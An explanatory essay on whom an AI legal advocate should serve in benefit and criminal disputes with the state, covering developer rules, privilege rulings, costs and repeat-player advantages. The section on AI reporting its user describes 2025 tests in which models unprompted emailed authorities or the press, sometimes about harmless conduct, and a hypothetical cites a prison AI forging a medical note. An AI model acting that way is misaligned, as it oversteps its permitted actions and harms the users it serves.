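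The 300 requests are the strongest argument for this answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that existing law may not cover acts that are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. If each request costs 20p to write and takes an official an hour to answer, the claimant spends £60 and uses up eight weeks of somebody's working time. When many people do this, they cause agentic flooding, a surge of AI-written requests that strains a public service. A lawyer's ordinary duties, which forbid pointless claims and wasting the court's time, would also rule out 300 hopeless requests. But no duty owed by a single advocate deals well with a million people each sending one lawful, pointless request.

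The private settlement shows what is wrong with a general balance. Suppose the settlement would certainly cancel her £4,000 debt, while fighting on gives her an 80% chance of the same result. Refusing the offer then costs her £800 on average. If she wins, 5,000 other people get £500 each, so her refusal is worth £2 million to them on average:

5,000 × £500 × 0.8 = £2,000,000.

An AI that gave each pound at stake for the strangers more than 1/2,500 of the weight it gave each pound at stake for the client would advise her to refuse. When thousands of strangers have a stake, giving their interests almost any weight is enough to outweigh hers, so she no longer has an advocate. A human lawyer who treated her this way would be using her as a test case without her consent.

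The other claimants' interests still matter, because an agency may concede one case to avoid a ruling that would help them all, as happened in Robodebt. The best way to balance their interests against the client's is for the AI to explain how her silence would affect them and then accept her choice. This approach would also bar the department from making the AI's silence a term of the settlement. American professional rules already forbid lawyers to agree, as part of a settlement, not to represent other clients. Similarly, no settlement should stop a model from finding the same software error in another claimant's papers.

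The table shows what each answer would lead an AI to do.

| Whom the AI serves | Undeclared income | Adverse ruling | Private settlement | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client alone | Hides it, and lies if that seems safe | Leaves it out if that helps | Accepts if it's best for her | Sends them if the pressure might help |
| The client within the law | Advises her to declare it and writes nothing false | Tells her and recommends addressing it | Explains the effect on others and lets her choose | Refuses |
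| The just outcome | Steers towards £1,980 | Cites it, and concedes if it is right | Opposes it unless others get redress | Refuses |
| Everyone affected | Presses her to repay | Cites it | Urges her to fight on | Refuses |

Of these options, serving the client within the law seems the best for an advocate AI. It is the only one that keeps the claimant in charge of her case without making the tribunal's work harder. Its weakness is that the settlement leaves thousands of other people paying debts they may not owe. But the department caused those debts, so it makes more sense to give the duty of correcting them to the department than to her.

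### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

People mostly use general chatbots, so in practice the developers' rules determine whom an advocate AI serves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses or other bodies that build services on Claude) and users. Claude normally gives Anthropic the most trust and users the least, although the order is not strict.

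The influence of whoever builds or pays for an AI is a problem in its own right. Suppose a charity or government department offers the claimant a service built on Claude, which makes it the operator. It could tell Claude to discuss only how to fill in forms. It could not make Claude hide her right to appeal, because operators may limit Claude's help but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also always be willing to tell her what it can't help with, so that she can look elsewhere. These protections are useful but fall well short of a lawyer's loyalty, since the department can still decide that its chatbot won't help anyone appeal.

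Claude's rules for dealing with the other side resemble those for lawyers. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate to the other party "without representing their interests in the negotiation". It should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", but it may withhold information. Arguing one side at a user's request doesn't count as lying. If Claude won't do part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly doing it badly. This last rule matters a great deal to claimants, who would struggle to tell whether an appeal was weak because Claude had deliberately written it badly or because their case was weak.

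In three of the four situations, these principles point to roughly what a law-abiding lawyer would do. Claude should refuse to write that she had no other income, leave the choice about the settlement to her, and decline to send the 300 requests. The principles give no clear answer on the adverse ruling, because they are general rules for an assistant, not a code for advocates. The current version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

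OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on its models, then those of users. The late-2025 version tells models not to pursue goals of their own, such as enforcing law or morality.

### An AI that reports its user

OpenAI had a reason to mention enforcement. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described tests in which the model could send emails, was told to act boldly and found signs of serious wrongdoing by its user. It sometimes contacted the authorities or the press without being asked. Other researchers found similar behaviour in several companies' models during 2025. The rate varied a lot between models and rose when the instructions urged them to act morally. In a few tests, models reported conduct that was obviously harmless. These were all simulations, mostly of corporate fraud,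 and none resembled a benefit appeal. But the claimant's cleaning money is a small-scale case of the same question, whether an AI should report its user.

There is a serious argument for reporting her. She concealed her earnings to get public money, which is probably an offence, and other people pay for it. A chatbot is not a lawyer, and she had no promise of a lawyer's confidentiality when she used it. People still use banks even though banks have to report suspected money laundering.

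The comparison with banks is weaker than it looks, because people don't have to confess to a bank to get a fair hearing. British law largely exempts lawyers from the duty to report money laundering when the information comes from a client seeking legal advice or fighting a case. Freedman's argument explains this exemption. If the claimant expects her AI to report her, she won't tell it about her earnings from cleaning, so it can't advise her to declare them and the department gains nothing.

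Mistakes would also be common. Suppose a million people ask an AI about their benefits, and 50,000 of them have committed fraud. If the AI reported 90% of those and 5% of everyone else, it would send 45,000 correct reports and 47,500 false ones, so slightly more than half of the people it reported would be innocent. Many of these innocent people would have described their own affairs badly, which is a common reason for needing help.

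Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, at least for now. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. It also concedes that an exemplary human professional might sometimes act differently. The rule seems right as a general one for a chatbot, but all three reasons could weaken, and none of them is loyalty to the user. An advocate AI needs a rule that would hold even if they did weaken, because its user has to tell it everything, and an AI that might report them would be useless for that even if its judgment were perfect.

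An AI that may decide for itself to report what the claimant tells it about her past is therefore not an advocate. It is more like the department's helpline, and she should be as careful with it. An advocate AI need not keep every secret, though. Many lawyers may break a confidence to prevent someone's death or serious injury, and their clients still trust them. An AI could have a similar exception if it were narrow, if the user knew about it beforehand, and if it covered future harm to people but not past conduct. Whether the department could compel disclosure of her conversations is a separate question, which depends on the law and not on how the AI behaves.

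### A different duty for the state's AI

The department's AI faces the same four situations from the other side. It may find a payslip that helps the claimant, a ruling in her favour, or the software error that affected thousands of people, and it can send far more letters than she can answer. An AI loyal to the department and trying to win would hide the payslip if it could, ignore the ruling, pay her off to protect the software, and send all the letters.

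The state's human representatives have long had a different duty. The US Supreme Court said in *Berger v. United States* (1935) that the government's interest in a prosecution is "not that it shall win a case, but that justice shall be done". In *Kerr v. Department for Social Development* (2004), a Northern Irish benefit case, Baroness Hale described benefit decisions as a cooperative investigation in which the department and the claimant both play a part. The reason is that a department has no legitimate interest in collecting money that nobody owes, so it should seek only the right result.

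The just-outcome answer therefore suits the state's AI much better than the claimant's. It would be unfair for her own AI to judge her against her will and on incomplete papers. The department has to decide what she owes anyway, and it has the records to do so properly.

Requiring an AI to follow the law is a lower standard, but an important one. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that human officials restrain a government partly because they can refuse unlawful orders and fear punishment if they obey, and that loyal AI henchmen would remove both restraints. In their example, an AI running an American prison forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and he loses his eyesight. He could have sued a human warden for damages, but the statute covers only a "person", and he can't sue the state either. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that before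 an AI receives government power, somebody should verify that it will obey the law even when told not to.

An AI that merely obeyed the law could still exploit a claimant's missed deadline, or leave out a helpful fact that no rule required it to mention. It would also need to know whose reading of the law to follow. An AI that accepted the agency's reading would have sent the Robodebt letters, despite the government lawyers' warning. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open a version of this problem, which is whether Congress may require the executive's AI to refuse the president's interpretation of the law. A benefits department could partly address the problem by making its AI learn from the cases the department loses. An AI that treated the agency's tribunal defeats over Robodebt as evidence about the law might have stopped the letters years earlier.

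This arrangement could be unfair to the taxpayer. If the claimant's AI argues as hard as the law allows while the department's AI looks for points in her favour, the tribunal may hear a lopsided case and cancel debts that people really owe. But the department's AI can have a duty to reach the right result and still argue forcefully that she owes £4,000 if the evidence shows it. The duty only stops it from winning by hiding things or wearing her down.

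A more worrying objection is that an instruction to seek the right result may change very little. An AI that learned from the department's past decisions could treat its past mistakes as correct, and managers with targets for recovering money may prefer an AI that does. The department could test for this before relying on the system. It could take 100 old files, add to each a payslip that proves the claimant right, and count how often the AI points out the payslip.

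## Who can supply the individual's AI, and at what level

A government department can test an AI on old case files before relying on it and refuse to buy one that ignores evidence such as payslips, but a claimant has to use whatever someone is willing to sell or give her. She needs a model that is good enough, from a supplier with no reason to please the department.

### Which models the public can get

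The models are the easiest thing to equalise. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, had published by late October: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A claimant can pay to use models like these, just as a department can.

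Kimi is also an open model, so people can run it on their own machines, where nobody can withdraw it or watch what they type. However, open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index, puts the average gap since January at four months. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models?*, commenters put DeepSeek's V4-Pro between five and nine months behind, depending on which closed models they treated as its equals.

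A few months probably matter little to someone appealing against a benefit decision. Her appeal may take that long, and by the hearing she may be able to use an open model better than whatever the department used to write the notice.

But few people can run the best open model at home. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to 송's Korean news report *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than eighty times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A large charity could rent suitable machines, but the claimant would have to choose a smaller, weaker model or pay a company to run Kimi for her, and that company could see her messages. Sharp and colleagues point out that once a model is free to download, computing power and engineering skill become the constraints.

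The state can also get some models that the public can't buy. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Developers keep other models for their own staff, at least for a time, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. These arrangements don't give a benefits officer a stronger model, but they are more worrying in a terrorism trial, where the evidence may have passed through a system that the defence can't use.

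Ordinary agencies mostly buy the same models as the public, on better terms. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each US federal agency its business version of ChatGPT for $1 for a year, and Anthropic made a similar offer. Because public bodies often buy slowly, a claimant with a good subscription may have a newer model than the official who reads her letter. But business contracts usually include promises about data storage and privacy that free users don't get, and judges have begun to care about those promises.

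### What it costs to use a model well

Suppose an American agency accuses a shopkeeper of claiming benefits while hiding business income. The file contains 1,000 pages of bank records, and both sides use Claude Opus 5.5. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. According to Willison's comparison, Opus costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. At 750 tokens a page, reading the file once costs $3, and writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning and notes costs another $1.

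| | Shopkeeper | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the file, at $4 each | $4 (one) | $400 (a hundred) |
| Extra records and legal databases | $0 | $1,000 |
| Paralegal, 20 hours at $150 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Forensic accountant, 20 hours at $400 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Total | $4 | $12,400 |

The hourly rates are within the ranges that *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) gives for American legal work. The other quantities are invented.

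Now suppose the case turns on one transfer, and a single reading has a 5% chance of spotting it. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one of n readings spots it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That gives 5% for one reading, 40% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the real gains would be smaller. Still, the next $36 spent on the model would probably help the shopkeeper more than any later spending on it, and a legal aid budget could easily cover that amount.

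Beyond that point, the shopkeeper is limited by the work of checking leads rather than by software. If each reading also produces three false leads, a hundred readings produce 300, and someone who understands bookkeeping has to sort through them. The shopkeeper knows what his own payments were for, which helps, but the agency has an accountant. AI accounts for only about 3% of the agency's spending here, so matching its AI budget would leave almost all of the difference in spending.

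### What defenders and legal aid offices have

In the United States, the government pays public defenders to represent people who can't afford a lawyer. A national workload study published by RAND in 2023 estimated that even a low-level felony takes about 35 hours of a lawyer's time. A lawyer working 2,080 hours a year could therefore handle about 59 such cases. *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, an essay arguing for AI in public defence, reports that many defenders handle between 100 and more than 400 cases a year, though not all are felonies. A single felony case can include dozens of hours of police body camera video.

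Tools for reviewing this evidence already exist. JusticeText transcribes interrogations and jail calls and can save hours of work, but according to the essay, statewide defender offices often can't afford it. Many offices ban AI because they fear exposing their clients' secrets.

The essay proposes a system that would run inside the defender's office and mark the moments in a video when police search someone, make an arrest or read a suspect his rights. A lawyer would then check each moment. The essay gives no test results, but the idea is sensible because over nine in ten American convictions come from plea bargains, and a lawyer who hasn't found an unlawful search can't use it to negotiate. The essay also warns that lawyers and courts may come to treat whatever the system marks as the only evidence that matters.

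The claimant with the £4,000 notice doesn't even have an overworked defender. Since 2013, legal aid in England and Wales has excluded most benefit disputes, so a solicitor normally can't get legal aid money to prepare her tribunal appeal. She may find a charity adviser, perhaps one who uses Caddy.

### The market, legal aid or the state

The market can offer a claimant the most capable models at the lowest price. But Sharp and colleagues expect companies to sell stronger reasoning and more agents to people who pay more, although a cheaper version may be good enough for many tasks. They also warn that people who use a model on the developer's servers have limited control over updates. The claimant's AI could change halfway through her appeal. People with few other sources of help will probably rely on AI most, so an outage or a bad update would hurt them most.

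A legal aid body would be more loyal and could share its experts among many people. At the prices in the shopkeeper's case, ten readings for each of 100,000 appeals would cost $4 million, and an hour of paralegal checking per appeal would cost $15 million. It could also run an open model on machines it controls. But most legal aid bodies have little money and few engineers, so someone else would have to pay.

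The state could pay for an advocate AI as a public option. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents built for the public good could fill in forms and look for unclaimed benefits. The obvious worry is that the state would be paying for the claimant's advocate while also being her opponent.

American law has faced this worry with public defenders. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), a public defender employed by an Iowa county was handling Russell Dodson's appeal against a robbery conviction. She decided the appeal was hopeless and asked to withdraw, and Dodson sued her under a statute that allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for the state. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by eight votes to one. It reasoned that a public defender doing a lawyer's ordinary work is the state's adversary, even though the state pays her, and that the state must respect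 her professional independence.

So an advocate can be publicly funded and still independent. But Shepard had professional duties that the county could not cancel, and a lawyer who breaks such duties can lose her licence. An AI holds no licence, and whoever can edit its instructions can change what it does for the client, so if the department could edit them, it would control its opponent's advocate.

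Dodson also lost because his lawyer was independent. If courts treated a state-funded AI the same way, a claimant could not use that statute to sue over its bad advice. A court might make an exception if the AI secretly passed her messages to the department, because in *Tower v. Glover* (1984) the Supreme Court allowed a similar claim against public defenders whom a prisoner accused of conspiring with officials.

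A government can also weaken an advocate by underfunding her. Two part-time public defenders in Mount Vernon and Burlington, Washington, each closed about 1,000 cases a year. In 2013 a federal judge found that the cities had deprived poor defendants of their right to a lawyer, although nobody had told the defenders what to argue.

Funders sometimes interfere directly as well. In 1996 Congress barred lawyers funded by the Legal Services Corporation, which supports civil legal aid, from challenging welfare laws in benefit cases. The Supreme Court struck down this rule in *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), but these lawyers still may not bring class actions. An AI with the same restriction could help every recipient of a Robodebt letter to appeal, but not to sue together.

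The best arrangement is probably for the state to fund an independent legal aid body that chooses its own model and writes its own instructions. A minister could still cut the budget, but a cut would be public and easier to fight than a quiet change to the AI's instructions. The cuts would probably fall on the people who check the AI's work, because they cost more than the AI does.

### When the vendor also works for the state

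Some vendors already supply both sides. In 2024 Axon, which sells police body cameras, launched a tool that drafts police reports with an OpenAI model, and a defendant may well use OpenAI's ChatGPT to check such a report for mistakes. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its website, starting with advice for job seekers, and Anthropic also sells tools to legal aid clinics. A law firm could not normally act for both sides in a dispute. A vendor could in theory pass one side's files to the other or adjust its model to please the bigger customer, but neither is a documented practice.

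Shared errors are a more likely problem and can occur without bad faith. Suppose the department's model and the claimant's model each overlook an exemption in 10% of the cases where it applies. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 1% of those cases. If both sides use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for both, they both miss it in 10%.

Switching to another company's model helps, but less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The claimant should still prefer a different model from the department's if she can find out which one it uses. Giving both sides the same model could therefore leave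 her worse off than giving her a different, equally good one.

Vendors' usage rules and safety filters can also limit the help an individual gets from AI. Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have forbidden tailored legal advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, although ChatGPT still answers legal questions. Safety filters could block work on criminal cases, because they screen for sexual violence, drugs, weapons and hacking, which are common subjects in defence files. The same filters could block a prosecutor's work, but a large government customer is better placed to negotiate an exemption, as Claude Gov suggests.

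The US government has already tried to use its contracts to change a vendor's rules. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A government could put similar pressure on a vendor to make its chatbot less useful for appeals, and the company might give way more easily because few people would notice. An open model running on a charity's own machines would be much harder to influence in this way.

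### Can the state read the conversation?

The claimant who earned undeclared money from cleaning needs to know whether the department could ever read what she told her AI. American judges have only just started to answer such questions, and two judges gave opposite answers on 10 February 2026.

Prosecutors in New York accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to work out possible defences. FBI agents searching his home seized devices and papers that included about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered whether two protections applied to the documents. Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer secret, and work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. The judge ruled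 for the prosecutors and gave his reasons a week later.

Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer. He added that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' messages and disclose them to others, including government regulators. In Rakoff's view, Heppner also had not consulted Claude to get legal advice. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give such advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. Work-product protection failed because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the documents. Rakoff wrote that if they had, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent.

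The other ruling came in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan discrimination case in which the plaintiff represented herself. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she replied that they "cannot discover what I think". The judge protected her material, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one had not revealed anything to an opponent. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his warning that the opposite rule would "nullify" the protection in nearly every modern drafting environment.

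By mid-2026, American courts had issued at least eight opinions on such questions in roughly four months, none from an appeal court, according to Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*. The table shows five of them.

| Case | Who used the AI | Could the opponent see the conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Yes |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | No |
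| *Morgan v. V2X* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | No, but he had to name the AI tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* | Party with lawyers, acting on his own | Mostly not, but he had to list the case documents he had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | Defendant without a lawyer | No, the court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI |

A person with no lawyer may have more protection than one who has a lawyer but consults an AI on their own, because the federal judges in *Warner* and *Morgan* treated the self-represented litigant as her own advocate. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* explains that Tate won despite having lawyers because the Texas rule is broader and protects material prepared "by or for a party".

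These rulings would be of limited help to the claimant even if she lived in the United States. Warner, Morgan and Tate were fighting private companies, while Heppner was fighting the state and lost. Work-product protection also starts only when someone prepares for litigation, so it probably wouldn't cover a conversation in which she asked a chatbot about her cleaning money a year before the notice arrived.

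English privilege rules predate chatbots and are not much more reassuring. Legal advice privilege covers lawyers, and in *Prudential* (2013) the UK Supreme Court refused to extend it to accountants who give tax advice. Litigation privilege covers communications made mainly for litigation, but in *Three Rivers* (2004) the House of Lords described it as limited to adversarial proceedings, and a benefits panel that asks its own questions is only partly adversarial. She would probably be most at risk in a fraud investigation in which police seized her phone.

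### Was *Heppner* right?

Curl and Kshirsagar agree that Heppner should have lost, because he was not talking to a lawyer or following a lawyer's instructions. They think Rakoff should have stopped there. Under his reasoning about privacy policies, a defendant who speaks no English could lose privilege by using an AI translator to talk to her lawyer, while a client who can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps it.

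Langan, Herrera and Nugent defend the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (2026). They point out that Anthropic may train models on users' messages unless the users opt out, and that researchers have got language models to reproduce parts of their training data. A secret could therefore come out in someone else's conversation. This risk is probably tiny, and it largely disappears when a provider does not train on users' messages. It seems too weak a reason to deny poorer clients a protection that richer ones can buy.

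Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) says the reasoning could also affect some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and recommends that lawyers oversee the AI. This is another reason to supply an advocate AI through a legal aid body, whose lawyers could direct clients to use it.

### Files that an advocate AI may not read

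Courts often let a party see an opponent's sensitive documents only under a protective order, which restricts what the party may do with them. Some of these orders now also restrict using AI on the documents. In *Morgan*, the judge allowed AI on confidential files only if the provider had promised by contract not to train on or disclose them, and to delete them on request. The judge acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap tools and might disadvantage people without lawyers.

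Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who represents himself. A protective order in the case required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting confidential files to an AI. He kept Airbnb's files on his own hard drive but gave an OpenAI agent access to the folder, and argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December a judge ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay some of Airbnb's legal costs, but refused to ban AI from the whole case.

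Such orders protect secrets, including those of people uninvolved in the case. But Tillman could not have met the terms in full, because he had no way to check what OpenAI kept in its backups. If a prosecutor disclosed sensitive files on similar terms, the defendant might be allowed to read them but not to use his AI on them. A legal aid office that ran an open model on its own machines could promise to delete everything. For sensitive files, that could matter much more than the model being three months behind the best closed one.

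An individual can sometimes benefit when a court makes the other side disclose how it used AI. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered a party to hand over the prompts its expert witness had used in her analysis, because an expert's method is open to challenge. By the same logic, a defendant could ask for the prompts a government expert used.

### An AI privilege

The state can also ask the company that runs the AI for a user's conversations. In December 2026, a California judge ordered the public release of ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Victims, their families and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI, which had fought to keep the conversations secret. The case concerns OpenAI's own conduct, so it is a poor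 guide to an ordinary appeal, but it shows that a court order can override a company's promise of privacy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege" like the one for talking to a lawyer or doctor. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have created one for AI conversations that would be privileged if held with a human professional. It reached the state Senate in February 2026, but a committee held it in March and it died in June, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

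The law professor Ira Robbins calls any privilege for conversations with AI premature. Existing privileges protect relationships with people who owe professional duties and answer for breaking them, and AI companies owe their users no comparable duties. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* adds that people could run ordinary business records through a chatbot just to hide them. Keeping conversations from a court is also hard to justify when the company can read them for its own purposes.

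The Center sees more immediate promise in technology. If a conversation stays on the user's device, or the provider processes it in a sealed environment where its own staff can't read it, the provider has nothing to hand over. This would not have protected Heppner, because the agents found the documents in his home.

A narrow privilege could meet most of these objections. It could cover only requests for help in a dispute with a public body, and only on a service whose provider cannot read or reuse the conversations. It could make exceptions for planned crimes and threats to life. The court could still obtain documents that already existed, so nobody could hide them by pasting them into a chatbot. The claimant could then ask what to do about her income from cleaning without giving investigators a written confession, and her AI could advise her to declare it.

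## What the state keeps when the AI is equal

Suppose the claimant with the £4,000 notice gets an AI as capable as the department's. It acts in her interests within the law, an independent legal aid body pays for it, and no investigator can read what she tells it. She still has one case, while the department has many thousands. The department also has powers that don't depend on how well either side argues.

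### The party that comes back

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter divided parties into repeat players and one-shotters. A repeat player, such as a prosecutor, a tax authority or an insurer, fights many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. A one-shotter goes to court rarely, and often over something that matters a great deal to her. A benefit claimant isn't a perfect example of a one-shotter, because she is paid every month and may have another dispute, but Galanter treats her as one if she can afford only one fight.

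She wants her debt cancelled. The department also cares about precedent, the rule that a higher tribunal may lay down for every similar case. Suppose it used one doubtful method to calculate 10,000 debts of £4,000 each, and its lawyers see a 40% chance that a higher tribunal would reject the method. Letting the tribunal rule would then cost the department £16 million on average:

0.4 × 10,000 × £4,000 = £16,000,000.

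Cancelling her debt costs the department £4,000. Accepting the offer is also much better for her than fighting on, which would give her only a 40% chance of the same result. A loyal AI would explain what her acceptance means for the other debtors and then probably advise her to take it. A better AI doesn't prevent this, because the more clearly it sets out the flaw, the more eager the department should be to settle.

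If the department settles the appeals it is likely to lose, the cases that reach a ruling are a skewed sample. Suppose ten appeals raise the same legal question. In five, the facts are sympathetic to the claimant and the department has a 30% chance of winning, while in the other five the claimant looks careless and the chance is 70%. If the department settles the first five, the law develops from cases it was likely to win.

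Galanter cites figures from the political scientist Robert Scigliano that show how selective a government can be. The US Solicitor General, who decides which cases the federal government takes to the Supreme Court, approved appeals in one in ten of the defeats the government could have appealed. Its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants generally won. Its record stood out more when somebody else appealed. In the mid-1960s it won 56% of those cases, although the side defending a judgment usually lost.

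A repeat player can also take more risk in each case, because its wins and losses average out over many cases. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of cancelling a £4,000 debt, which makes her appeal worth £2,400 on average. If losing would mean falling behind on the rent, she may accept an offer to cancel only £2,000. The department saves an average of £400 per settlement, or £4 million over 10,000 of them. She may accept the offer even if her AI tells her it is too low, because she still can't afford to lose.

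Galanter doubted that a good lawyer, though a repeat player, could make up for a client's inexperience. Large clients get continuity, better records and advice before a dispute begins. Lawyers for one-shotters often worked for small fees and processed cases in bulk. A lawyer for individuals also can't give up one case to help win later ones, as a prosecutor or an insurer can, because that would betray the first client. An advocate AI could easily give each person more attention than those lawyers did, but it owes each client the same loyalty, so it can't sacrifice one client's case for another's either.

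| What a repeat player has | What an equally good AI would change |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law and procedure | Removes most of the advantage |
| Control of the forms and records | Little, beyond better requests for documents |
| Familiarity with judges and officials | Little |
| The ability to lose one case and gain over many | Nothing |
| A choice of which cases reach a ruling | Little, while each AI serves one client at a time |
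| Influence over new legislation | Little for one person |
| The means to see that favourable rules are applied | A good deal |

The last row matters because a new right doesn't help people who never claim it. Galanter cites a study of Detroit's landlord and tenant court after the law gave tenants new defences. Tenants raised them in only 3% of cases, and landlords still got everything they asked for in 97%. A current AI would probably mention such a defence in its first answer.

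### How often governments win

Galanter presented his argument as conjecture, and other researchers later tested part of it by counting who wins on appeal. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, 1987) sampled 5,904 decisions by sixteen American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. State and big-city governments won 60.2% of their cases.

That figure overstates their advantage. Appeal courts usually uphold the earlier decision, and these governments had brought the appeal in only 29% of their cases. A fairer comparison is how often each side won its own appeals. Large governments won 42.9% of their appeals against individuals, and individuals won 34.5% of theirs, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. This gap is uncertain because governments brought only 105 of those appeals, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 19 points.

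Wheeler and colleagues considered three explanations: the law favours governments, judges favour them, or governments are better at litigation. A general bias towards public authority should have helped small-town governments too, but they did slightly worse than their individual opponents, which suggests that experience and resources mattered more than bias. The type of lawyer probably does not explain the whole difference. In disputes between private parties, the stronger side kept an advantage of about five points even when both had a law firm. However, that comparison left out governments and could not account for differences in quality between firms.

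Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016) come closer to asking what would happen if both sides had equally good advocates. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, they analysed 4,736 judges' votes in federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 and scored each side's legal team on courtroom experience, law school and size. In a typical case, a judge was 37 percentage points more likely to vote for the side appealing if that side was the federal government. After adjusting for the quality of the lawyers, they still found a difference of 36 points. When somebody else appealed against the government, a judge was 8 points less likely to vote for the side appealing, or 7 after the same adjustment.

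So the government's lawyers are good, but their quality seems to explain little of its success. The scores are crude, but a better measure would have to give a very different result for lawyer quality to explain a gap of that size. There are two main rival explanations.

One explanation is that the government selects which cases to appeal. If it appeals only when it has a strong case, it will win often even if the judges don't favour it. The large gap between its record as appellant and as defender fits this explanation well.

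Kritzer (2003), in *The Government Gorilla*, put more weight on the government's power to make the rules. According to Szmer and colleagues, he argued that a government writes the laws that courts apply and also organises and staffs the courts. Szmer and colleagues interviewed more than 60 judges, some of whom agreed in part. One said that Congress had written burdens of proof and standards of review that often favour the government. Others trusted the government's lawyers more because those lawyers tended to admit the weak points of their own case.

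An earlier study by the political scientist Kevin McGuire found that the government's advantage in the US Supreme Court disappeared once he accounted for lawyers' experience. Szmer and colleagues suggest that the two levels of court may differ. They lacked the data to separate Kritzer's explanation from the others.

A government's high win rate alone can't show whether a court is biased. Ramseyer and Rasmusen report that the Japanese government wins roughly 75% to 95% of the suits against it, and that some people in Japan suspect it of manipulating the judges. But fair judges could produce the same win rate if many of the suits were hopeless.

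A low win rate for the state can mislead too. In Britain, claimants have for years won around seven in ten tribunal hearings about Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults, but the department still gains from every wrong refusal that nobody challenges. Suppose it sends 1,000 people notices demanding money they don't owe, and 300 of them appeal and win. The department has lost every hearing but still collects from the other 700.

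### Powers that no AI provides

Those 700 people lose because the department decides first, and its decision takes effect unless someone challenges it, usually within a deadline. The claimant's AI can usefully track the deadline for her, but it can't reverse the rule so that the debt disappears unless the department goes to a tribunal.

The department can also demand evidence. British law lets its investigators require employers and banks to provide information, and an Act passed in 2025 lets it require banks to look for accounts that may break the rules of certain benefits. The claimant can ask the tribunal to order someone to produce a document or to summon a witness. Her AI can write an excellent application, but she still has to persuade a judge and know roughly what she is looking for. The gap is wider in criminal cases because the police can search homes and seize phones, and the defence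 depends on what they disclose.

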